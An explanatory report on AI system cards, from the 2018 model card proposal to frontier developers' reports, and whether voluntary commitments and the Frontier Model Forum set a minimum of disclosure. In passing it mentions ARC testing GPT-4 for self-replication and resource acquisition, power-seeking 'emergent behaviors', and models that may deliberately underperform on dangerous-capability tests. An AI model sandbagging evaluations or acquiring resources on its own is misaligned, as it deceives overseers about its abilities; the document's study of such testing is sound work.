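# System cards and whether AI companies can agree on a minimum of disclosure without regulation

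## Where system cards came from and what a disclosure floor would be

A system card is a report that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer publishes alongside a new model or product. It describes what the model can do, what risks the developer found, how the developer tested for them and which safeguards it added. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publish such reports. Some use the title "model card" or include the material in a technical report, but "system card" is the general name. The most important companies for this subject are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

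Each company mostly decides for itself what its card contains. If a developer finds in testing that its new model helps with a dangerous task more readily than the last one did, it can publish the finding, soften it or leave it out, and readers usually can't tell which it chose. If it publishes, journalists may write about the finding as if it were unique to that model, customers may move to a competitor, and politicians may quote it. A rival whose model behaves the same way avoids this penalty for candor if it never ran the test or kept quiet about the result.

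One proposed remedy is a disclosure floor, a minimum set of information that every frontier developer would publish about every major model, even when it reflects badly on the company. A weaker remedy is a shared template, a common list of defined items for every developer's system card to fill in. A company could still leave the template's line for biological weapons tests blank, but doing so would breach a floor that covered those tests.

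Governments could impose a floor by law. It is less clear whether companies could agree on one through a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty for breaking it. The history of these documents is relevant because researchers have offered developers templates since 2018, and developers have filled them in much as they pleased.

### The model card

The convention began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They had narrow models in mind, such as face detectors and comment filters, which police forces, employers and hospitals were starting to use. Outsiders kept finding faults in these models after release,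 and buyers had no document that would have warned them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition failed on her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the same for AI models, with separate results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. They designed the model card around that idea and gave it nine sections.

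- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type of model, under what license, and where to send questions.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: whatever might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting.
- Metrics: the measures of performance the developer chose, the reasons for choosing them, and the uncertainty around them.
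- Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results and why the developer picked them.
- Training data: the same information for the data the model learned from or, where that is impossible, at least how groups are distributed in it.
- Quantitative analyses: the results themselves, factor by factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, risks to health or safety, steps taken to reduce harm, and uses that are especially fraught.
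- Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, including groups missing from the test data.

The first of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a smile detector, which the researchers tested on a public set of celebrity photographs. They reported four error rates by gender and age. When the detector labeled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. It also missed real smiles more often among men than among women. The researchers concluded that the detector suited jobs like finding cheerful photographs, where spotting a smile matters more than confirming that there is none. They listed emotion detection as an unsuitable use.

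The second card covers a classifier that Jigsaw developed to score online comments for toxicity. The test used artificial sentences with different identity terms swapped in. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Both sets of results appear on the card, which makes it an early case of a developer's own staff publishing an unflattering number. This disclosure was easy, though, because Jigsaw had already replaced the version that performed badly.

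Mitchell and colleagues did not want the card to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and the toxicity card lists its training data as proprietary. They acknowledged the main weakness, that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as a complement. They argued that companies might still take part for commercial reasons, because once cards became standard, buyers could compare models and choose well. That incentive depends on every developer reporting. If only some do, the comparison can go against those that reported most.

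Two related proposals came out in the same year. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that each dataset come with a document describing its motivation, composition, collection and recommended uses, like the datasheets that come with electronic components. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM modeled their proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, an often voluntary document in which a manufacturer reports its own tests and states that a product meets a standard. The IBM group recognized that suppliers might choose metrics and test conditions that flattered their products, so they wanted both codified. They thought that precise enough specifications could let the industry avoid the burden of third-party testing. But a declaration of conformity requires an existing standard, and there was none for AI services.

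### What authors filled in and what they left empty

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the model card and issued guidelines for writing one, which makes it close to a natural test of a template without a disclosure floor. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a snapshot of the site from October 1, 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then used a program to identify the sections in each card by keyword, so a mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact.

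| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most authors explained how they had trained the model, but fewer than one in five wrote anything the program could recognize as limitations or test results. The average card was 191 words long, and even the top hundred averaged only 521. The practice was not maturing either, since the share of cards with a training section rose over time while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. The share with an environmental impact section also rose, because model-building software had automatically inserted text in 542 of the 639 cards that had one.

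Liang and colleagues interpreted the gap as partly a reluctance to admit weakness, and compared it with scientists' habit of playing down the limits of their studies. Model cards have no peer reviewers to object. This may be right, but the numbers fit another explanation about as well, which is that authors skip the sections that take more work. They left out test results even more often than limitations, although test results are often flattering. Evaluations have to be run and written up, whereas authors already have the training settings. The automatic environmental sections also fit this explanation.

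A keyword search can show that a section exists, but not that it is honest or complete. The 6,392 accounts behind the cards also presumably include many hobbyists and students, who may not document models the way a company with safety and press staff does. Still, most authors who had a recommended format to follow skipped the parts that a buyer or regulator would most want.

The same researchers tested whether better documentation increases downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' weekly downloads for three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first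 batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than in the comparison group. The researchers suspected that Thanksgiving had weakened the effect. The result is suggestive at best, and it concerns only having a card at all. The experiment did not test whether an author gains or loses by including bad news.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller survey, found fuller cards. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it graded, over 90% covered model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% included anything on interpretability, meaning how a person might understand why the model produces a given output. The two studies used different categories, so they don't establish a clear trend, but the cards in both covered technical description best.

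### From the model to the system

In February 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the software that ranks posts in an Instagram user's feed. Its blog post *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that a product usually combines several models with ordinary software and human decisions. One image classifier might help to flag harmful content in one part of a product and recommend posts in another, and a card about the classifier alone would describe neither use. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the accompanying technical paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, presented the system card as a successor to datasheets, FactSheets and model cards that would give readers an overview of a system's components.

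Meta wrote its system cards for ordinary users as well as experts, and it acknowledged two problems that later developers would also face. A card goes out of date as the system changes, and too much detail can help people attack or game the system. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold some detail, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding it for that reason or for its own convenience.

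A month later, two computer scientists at the University of Houston used the same name for a very different document. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) covers algorithms that inform bail, credit and similar decisions. Its system card is the scorecard of a formal audit, with 56 criteria in a four-by-four grid. The rows are data, model, code and the whole system, and the columns are development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Each criterion becomes a colored arc on a set of concentric circles, from red for the worst result to green for the best. Missing documentation would appear as a poor mark, so a developer could not skip a criterion unnoticed, which brings the design close to a disclosure floor. But the paper leaves objective standards for scoring each criterion to future work, and without them, two auditors could color the same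 system differently.

The frontier developers followed Meta's version. In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group of users a preview of DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, and published a document titled "Risks and Limitations" with it. OpenAI later treated this as its first system card. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, of October 2023, links to it under a file name containing the words "system card". The document covered risks including racial and gender bias, explicit images and disinformation. It also said that even a harmless preview might do indirect harm by encouraging others to invest in similar technology. The timing was better than it had been for GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, OpenAI had let businesses use GPT-3 while scholars were still probing it for bias.

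OpenAI drew bad publicity for the problems it disclosed in the DALL·E 2 document, an early example of the penalty for candor. Vice covered the findings under the headline *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, and OpenAI replied that it had put safeguards in place and that only selected users had access. The AI Incident Database then recorded the matter as *Incident 179*. The entry notes that the developers had cited the risks, but it still lists OpenAI as the alleged developer of a system that harmed minority groups. A company that had published nothing about its image generator would have given the database less to record. The headline and the database entry aren't evidence that OpenAI lost business, and it kept publishing system cards. Anthropic faced a stronger reaction of the same kind in 2025, after it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.

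### GPT-4 and the turn to dangerous capabilities

The reports that frontier developers publish now clearly descend from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023. A footnote in it lists the model card paper, Meta's blog post and OpenAI's own DALL·E 2 document as inspiration, but not the audit scorecard from Houston.

A smile detector has an intended use, and its developer can test how well it works for different people. GPT-4 could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so OpenAI asked what someone might do with it and what it might do by itself. The system card covers twelve areas of risk. Some, such as privacy and unfair treatment of groups, would have been familiar in 2019. Others were new, including conventional and unconventional weapons, cybersecurity, and what OpenAI called risky emergent behaviors, such as a model pursuing long-term plans or gathering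 power and resources. On social bias, the problem that had led to the model card, OpenAI reported qualitative evidence that GPT-4 reinforced stereotypes.

The methods had also changed. From August 2022 OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws as an attacker would. It reported results for both an early version with few safeguards and the version it released. It printed examples of harmful answers from the early version and gave figures for the improvement. The released model, for example, produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle in some cases", that it had picked its examples by hand, and that its testers came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and from academia or industry.

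OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The preliminary conclusion was that it probably could not yet. This was an early outside assessment, meaning an examination of a developer's models or safeguards by a body the developer does not own or run.

A negative result like ARC's is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it, meaning the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. OpenAI warned in the card that further training, or prompting a model to reason step by step, could produce sudden jumps in ability in the same underlying model. It also excluded customers' own fine-tuning of GPT-4 from the card's scope. So "probably not yet" described the model as ARC had tested it, and more thorough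 elicitation might have led to a different answer.

Despite this new material, much of what model cards had covered was missing. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size or architecture, the computing power used to train it, or how the company had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Those omissions would have left the training data section of a 2019 model card, and part of its model details, close to empty. The Hugging Face authors had described these things most readily, whereas OpenAI, a leading company with competitors, wrote at length about risks but said little about how it had made the model.

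The cards also grew longer, though unevenly. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed one or two pages, while the GPT-4 card had 60 by the count in *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing site, counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and more than 200 pages in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### A form that nobody fixed

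No standards body settled what these documents must contain, though there were attempts at common guidance. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and advocacy groups, published draft recommendations titled *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles* (2021), which included suggested headings for documenting datasets. When Meta extended its system cards across Facebook and Instagram, it wrote that "there isn't an industry standard way to do this" and devised its own uniform approach.

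US officials distinguished model cards from system cards much as Meta had. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, part of a report by the federal telecommunications agency, describes a model card as covering a model's performance and context, and a system card as covering how an entire system, often several models working together, performs a task. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) compares system cards with federal guidance and finds that the guidance imposes no single standard on the companies. New templates keep appearing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets out one for reporting test results, with procedures for proposing changes and resolving conflicts.

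Frontier developers now have a rough standard in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. But each company writes its own framework, so two developers can both report that they followed theirs after running quite different tests.

ARC's test of GPT-4 suggests what a floor would have to add to a shared template. A template might have a line for self-replication where OpenAI could write "probably not yet", but a competitor could leave it blank. A floor would require the competitor to answer too. To make the answers comparable, each company would also have to state which version of the model the testers had, who the testers were, what tools and time they had, and whether they could train the model further. A developer may have commercial or security reasons to withhold any of these details.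 The companies would have to agree on each of them, for cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as self-replication, and revise the list as new models made the old tests too easy.

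## What companies have promised governments they will publish

Most frontier developers have already promised governments that they will publish something about the risks of their models. Seven American companies agreed to a list of commitments with the White House in July 2023. The Group of Seven (G7) issued a code of conduct that October, and sixteen companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. If any of these texts already set a minimum for disclosure, the companies would only need to keep their promises instead of negotiating a new agreement.

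If a developer finds before release that its new model gives more help with a biological weapon than its last model did, a few phrases in each text determine how much the developer must tell the public.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, and the sixth describes a system card in all but name. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope that they released to the public. Each report should include:

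- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as the results are "responsible to publicly disclose";
- major weaknesses that affect what the model is suitable for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

The companies also promised to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, and to pay significant attention in red-teaming to subjects that include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and bias. A signatory therefore could not avoid reporting biological results simply by not running the tests. Of the promises discussed here, this one comes closest to setting a minimum for disclosure.

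The exception for dangerous capabilities leaves a large gap because each company decides for itself what is responsible to disclose. The developer in the example could report that it had run biological tests and withhold the scores. The exception does not extend to the results of adversarial testing, but the two categories overlap. Experts who try to extract weapons advice from a model are both evaluating a dangerous capability and testing the model adversarially, so the company could choose whichever label suited it.

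The scope is also unclear. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This could mean the frontier as of July 2023, in which case the promise covers nearly every major model since. It could also mean a frontier that moves as new models come out, in which case a company owes a report only when it releases the most powerful model on the market. Under either reading, the promise excludes models that a company uses only internally, because the duty to report begins with a public release.

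Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented the list as a first step toward binding rules. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whether a state or foreign law would count. Another White House accord followed in September 2026.

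### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7 began its work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and its leaders agreed on a code of conduct on October 30, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the AI policy advocacy group CAIDP. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions. Action 3 calls for developers to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" on all significant new releases, covering safety evaluations, limitations, risks to society and red-teaming results. Parts of it match the White House list word for word, but the G7 added risks to human rights and asked developers to keep the reports up to date. Under Action 5, developers should also disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

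On paper, the G7 code is more demanding than the White House text. Action 3 has no exception for dangerous capabilities, and the code covers "the most advanced" systems, so it also applies to a developer slightly behind the leader. But the G7 wrote the code as guidance from governments that organizations may choose to endorse. It uses "should" throughout and lists the contents of a report only as examples. Under the code, the developer in the example should publish details of its biological tests. Leaving them out would break a promise of its own only if it had endorsed the code, and even then it could argue that the list was illustrative.

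The G7 had committed to finding a way to monitor the code and gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire on February 7, 2025. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections and mostly concerns companies rather than models. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 of the submissions. One section asks whether an organization publishes clear reports on what its systems can do and where they fall short. Developers can respond by describing or linking to their system cards, and the large model developers relied heavily on such documents. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices,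 ten combined these with material on specific models, and only one wrote mainly about models. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many described red-teaming programs, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate existing practices from plans.

The OECD checks very little of this. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. OECD staff confirm that the organization comes from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The instructions also tell companies to leave out confidential or proprietary data. The OECD may remove a participant from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting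 contrary to its own submission, a stronger sanction than any in the White House or Seoul texts. However, someone other than the staff would first have to discover the inaccuracy. The developer with the worrying biological result could answer every question truthfully by explaining how it tests for such risks, without disclosing what it found.

Many participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first round. They said a ranking could "penalise honesty" and put companies off taking part. A company with weak practices might be expected to make the same argument, and Bogen and colleagues noted that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps between them and their peers.

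Bogen and colleagues recommended that the OECD identify some minimum reporting expectations, along with quantitative measures that would make answers easier to compare. Version 2.0, launched on May 28, 2026, has a more structured form and distinguishes model developers from companies that build or deploy applications. That distinction would allow the OECD to ask more of frontier developers in future. The main aim of the update is wider participation, especially by small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) counts more than 50 organizations that have pledged to complete the form, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transit operator RATP and a preparatory school. For now the framework is a shared template for describing how a company governs AI, and findings about any particular model would still have to come from a system card.

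### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments grew out of a British initiative. In 2023 the UK government asked leading companies to publish their AI safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested what they might contain. The following May, the UK and South Korea held a summit in Seoul and announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

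The list was more international than the White House's, with companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. DeepSeek, another prominent Chinese developer, was not among the twenty, but it had signed a separate set of safety commitments with sixteen other Chinese companies in December 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

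The central promise is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text, which groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

- **Managing risk (I to V).** Signatories will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They will set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and set out what they would do if a model reached one. If they cannot bring the risk below the threshold, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. They will also keep investing in their ability to do these things.
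- **Accountability (VI).** Signatories will adhere to the first five commitments and assign staff and resources to them. The accountability here is internal to the company.
- **Transparency (VII and VIII).** Signatories will tell the public how they are carrying out the first six commitments, subject to an exception, and explain what part outsiders play in their risk assessments.

Most observers took this to be a promise about frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, summarized it as a commitment to develop and publish them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described it the same way and welcomed it as unusually concrete. The post added that hardly anyone paid attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

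Outsiders can hold a company to what its published framework says. Under commitment II, a signatory should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. If its approach changes, it has to say so publicly and explain why. But a framework describes what a company will do with its models in general, and it doesn't have to include any test results.

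### What a signatory could withhold

Commitment VII requires public transparency except where it would "increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The wording leaves unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions or only to the one for commercial information. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding information.

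Under these terms, the developer in the example would have to assess the biological risk and check the result against its own threshold, including how close the model came. If the model fell just short, the developer could publish a sentence saying that it had assessed the model under its framework and that the model had crossed no threshold. It could leave out the score, the increase since the last model, the remaining distance to the threshold, who ran the tests and how much elicitation they had attempted. If anyone objected, it could reply that detailed results would show attackers which model to use, and that its testing methods were commercially valuable.

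A signatory would find it harder to keep quiet about a model that crossed the threshold, but the text may allow even that. A signatory can still deploy such a model if safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. The company could report that the risk was within its limits with safeguards in place, and argue that describing the model's underlying ability more fully would help people misuse it.

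A company that withheld the biological result only to avoid bad headlines, or because its competitors had published nothing similar, would be breaking its promise. Outsiders would struggle to catch it, though, because the company itself weighs the harm of publishing against the benefit to society, and it doesn't have to say that it left something out or explain why.

Governments may learn more than the public does. Signatories "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, "as appropriate". The text gives no dates or required contents for this private reporting. Signatories also have a duty to assess models during training, so a company may know of a risk months before it releases anything. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses who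 should receive information at that stage.

Commitment VIII is even weaker. A signatory must explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework. A company that used no outside assessment could comply by saying so, which would still be useful to readers.

### How far Seoul reaches individual models

The Seoul text explicitly mentions reports on models only once, in a paragraph on current best practices before the numbered commitments. There the signatories affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the heading of the White House's sixth commitment. The Seoul text omits the rest of that heading, on fairness and bias, and everything under it, including the promise of a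 report for each significant release and the list of what a report should include.

Commitment VII could be read more generously, as requiring companies to publish something about each risk assessment. It calls for transparency about the implementation of commitment I, which requires an assessment before each frontier model is deployed. Several leading developers were already issuing system cards in 2024, which supports treating the cards as part of "current best practices". But the text sets no timetable for individual models, so a signatory could argue that one general statement a year is enough. A launch post with some benchmark scores, a few limitations and a list of prohibited uses would arguably satisfy the sentence on reporting. The Seoul commitments therefore require a published safety framework but set few requirements for what a system card should contain.

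The governments also did not appoint anyone to check compliance. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, when the OECD also launched its questionnaire. Both advanced company-level disclosure, through published policies and answers about governance. By then the summits had begun to cover much more than severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a shift from the dangers of frontier AI at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to the practical effects of AI at New Delhi in February 2026.

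In New Delhi, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymized, aggregated analyses of how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reported that India's technology ministry wanted evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also agreed to improve how they evaluate AI across languages and cultures.

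This was new, since the earlier texts did not cover public data on usage. It could even produce unflattering findings, such as a model's poor performance in Hindi or Tamil. But neither of the two pledges concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's safety thresholds. The New Delhi pledges left the Seoul commitments in place but did not fill their gap on system cards. The developer in the example could publish detailed statistics on how office workers used its model and still withhold its biological results.

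The four instruments that deal with safety disclosure compare as follows.

| Instrument | Date | Signatories | What they must publish | Required contents | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 at first | A report on each significant public release beyond the frontier | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, adversarial test results | Nobody named | None stated |
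| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Open to any organization | Reports on significant releases, and risk policies (guidance only) | A similar list, given as examples | Nobody named in the code | None stated |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | A safety framework, and how the company is carrying it out | Thresholds, safeguards and procedures; no list for individual models | Nobody named | None stated |
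| OECD reporting framework | February 2025 | 25 reports in the first round | Yearly answers about the organization's practices | An answer to every question | OECD, for completeness only | Possible removal from the OECD's list |

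## The Frontier Model Forum and the 2026 White House accord

The companies have their own organization, the Frontier Model Forum, in which they could settle what a system card must contain. None of their promises to governments did so. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In September 2026 some of these companies signed a new accord with the White House, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body. Any of these efforts could in principle produce a minimum of disclosure.

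### How the Forum works

The Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and similar business groups. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member fees fund it, an executive director runs it, and an operating board of member representatives oversees it. It does not lobby. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists one board member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report gives the Forum's operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, which is very little compared with what its members spend on AI.

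In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies also announced plans for an advisory board with people from a range of backgrounds. The Forum's current description of its governance covers only the executive director and the operating board. If the Forum wrote a disclosure rule, the companies that had to follow it would presumably decide whether to approve it.

The Forum does have a usable way to decide which models count, a question the 2023 White House text left open. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company slightly behind the leader would usually still be covered, and the threshold rises as models improve.

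To join the Forum, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a track record of safety, and that it intends to contribute to the Forum's work. The evidence for the track record includes "documentation", but the Forum does not say what the documents should contain. It could add minimum contents for system cards to that criterion, although a company that disliked them could stay out.

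### Public guidance on testing

The Frontier Model Forum published its first guidance on safety testing, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, in July 2024, after interviews and workshops with experts from its member firms. Most of it explains how to run a sound test. It recommends that developers consult specialists in the relevant danger and test the finished product with its safeguards as well as the underlying model. It also recommends varying the wording of prompts, because small changes can shift scores a lot, and testing for both ordinary use and deliberate attack.

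The Forum also advises developers to consider measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly, and people with a search engine answer 50%. The developer's system card could report the 60% or the ten-point difference, and the difference sounds much less alarming. The Forum says the choice should depend on context.

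The Forum recommends "a nuanced approach" to disclosure and suggests publishing some of a test's prompts or data and hiding the rest. Publishing a test's data, methods and analysis lets outsiders reproduce the test and judge whether it is valid, and secrecy can make it harder to agree on which safeguards are necessary. But published details can help attackers and let a developer tune its model to the test. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores hard to trust.

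This is reasonable advice about how much of a test to publish, but it leaves open whether a developer should publish its score. Gaming and leaked questions are reasons to keep the test secret, but not the score. The risk of helping attackers might sometimes be a reason to withhold the score. The Forum makes no recommendation that companies report results that reflect badly on them.

In 2025 the Forum turned to the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. Between April and August it issued four technical reports, on capability assessments, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments, and in February 2026 it issued another on cyber risks. The first, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes three common ways for a developer to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability.

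- **Relative capability assessment.** The developer compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it poses no greater risk.
- **Bottleneck assessment.** Experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as practical laboratory technique. The developer then tests whether the model can supply it.
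- **Threat simulation assessment.** Novices attempt a long sequence of steps from a simulated attack, some with the model and some without. The developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

These methods differ greatly in the effort they require and the strength of the evidence they produce. A developer can run a benchmark quickly, whereas a simulation needs human participants and much more time. A low benchmark score may mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, and the Forum advises developers to check for both.

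The developer in the earlier example, whose new model gives more help with biological weapons than its last one, could not easily rely on a comparison between the two. It might instead test for a bottleneck and report that the model still could not teach a novice to work in a laboratory, or run a full simulation and find a worrying effect. The Forum would accept either method. It presents the report as a snapshot of current practice and says that any method rigorously linking evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid". That flexibility makes sense in a young science, but in the report the Forum does not ask companies to state in their system cards which method they used.

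### Reporting tiers for biology

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which came closer to specifying what companies should disclose. The brief sorts the information from a biological safety test into three tiers by who should see it. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Who sees it | Information |
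|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; general methods; methods of public benchmarks; participants' background; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; public benchmark results; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed results and their interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
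| 3 | Those directly responsible, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

To follow these guidelines, the developer in the example would by default have to publish a report that names the model, describes the kinds of test, and gives the model's accuracy on benchmarks alongside the performance of human participants. The report would also have to state the general level of risk before and after safeguards, and the study's limitations. Under the Seoul commitments, the same developer could have published one sentence saying that the model had crossed no threshold.

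The asterisks weaken this considerably. If results show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum allows researchers to withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk. Some experts wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If developers followed both pieces of advice, system cards would give the most detail when the results were reassuring.

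Security is a real reason for this, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But a company that only wanted to avoid bad headlines could give the same reason.

Another difficulty is elicitation, which is how testers enhance a model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The Forum puts the details in the second tier. Many experts thought the public should have them, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the first tier. In a footnote, the Forum suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours its testers spent, or broad facts such as whether the model had tools. Even this would help readers judge a negative result.

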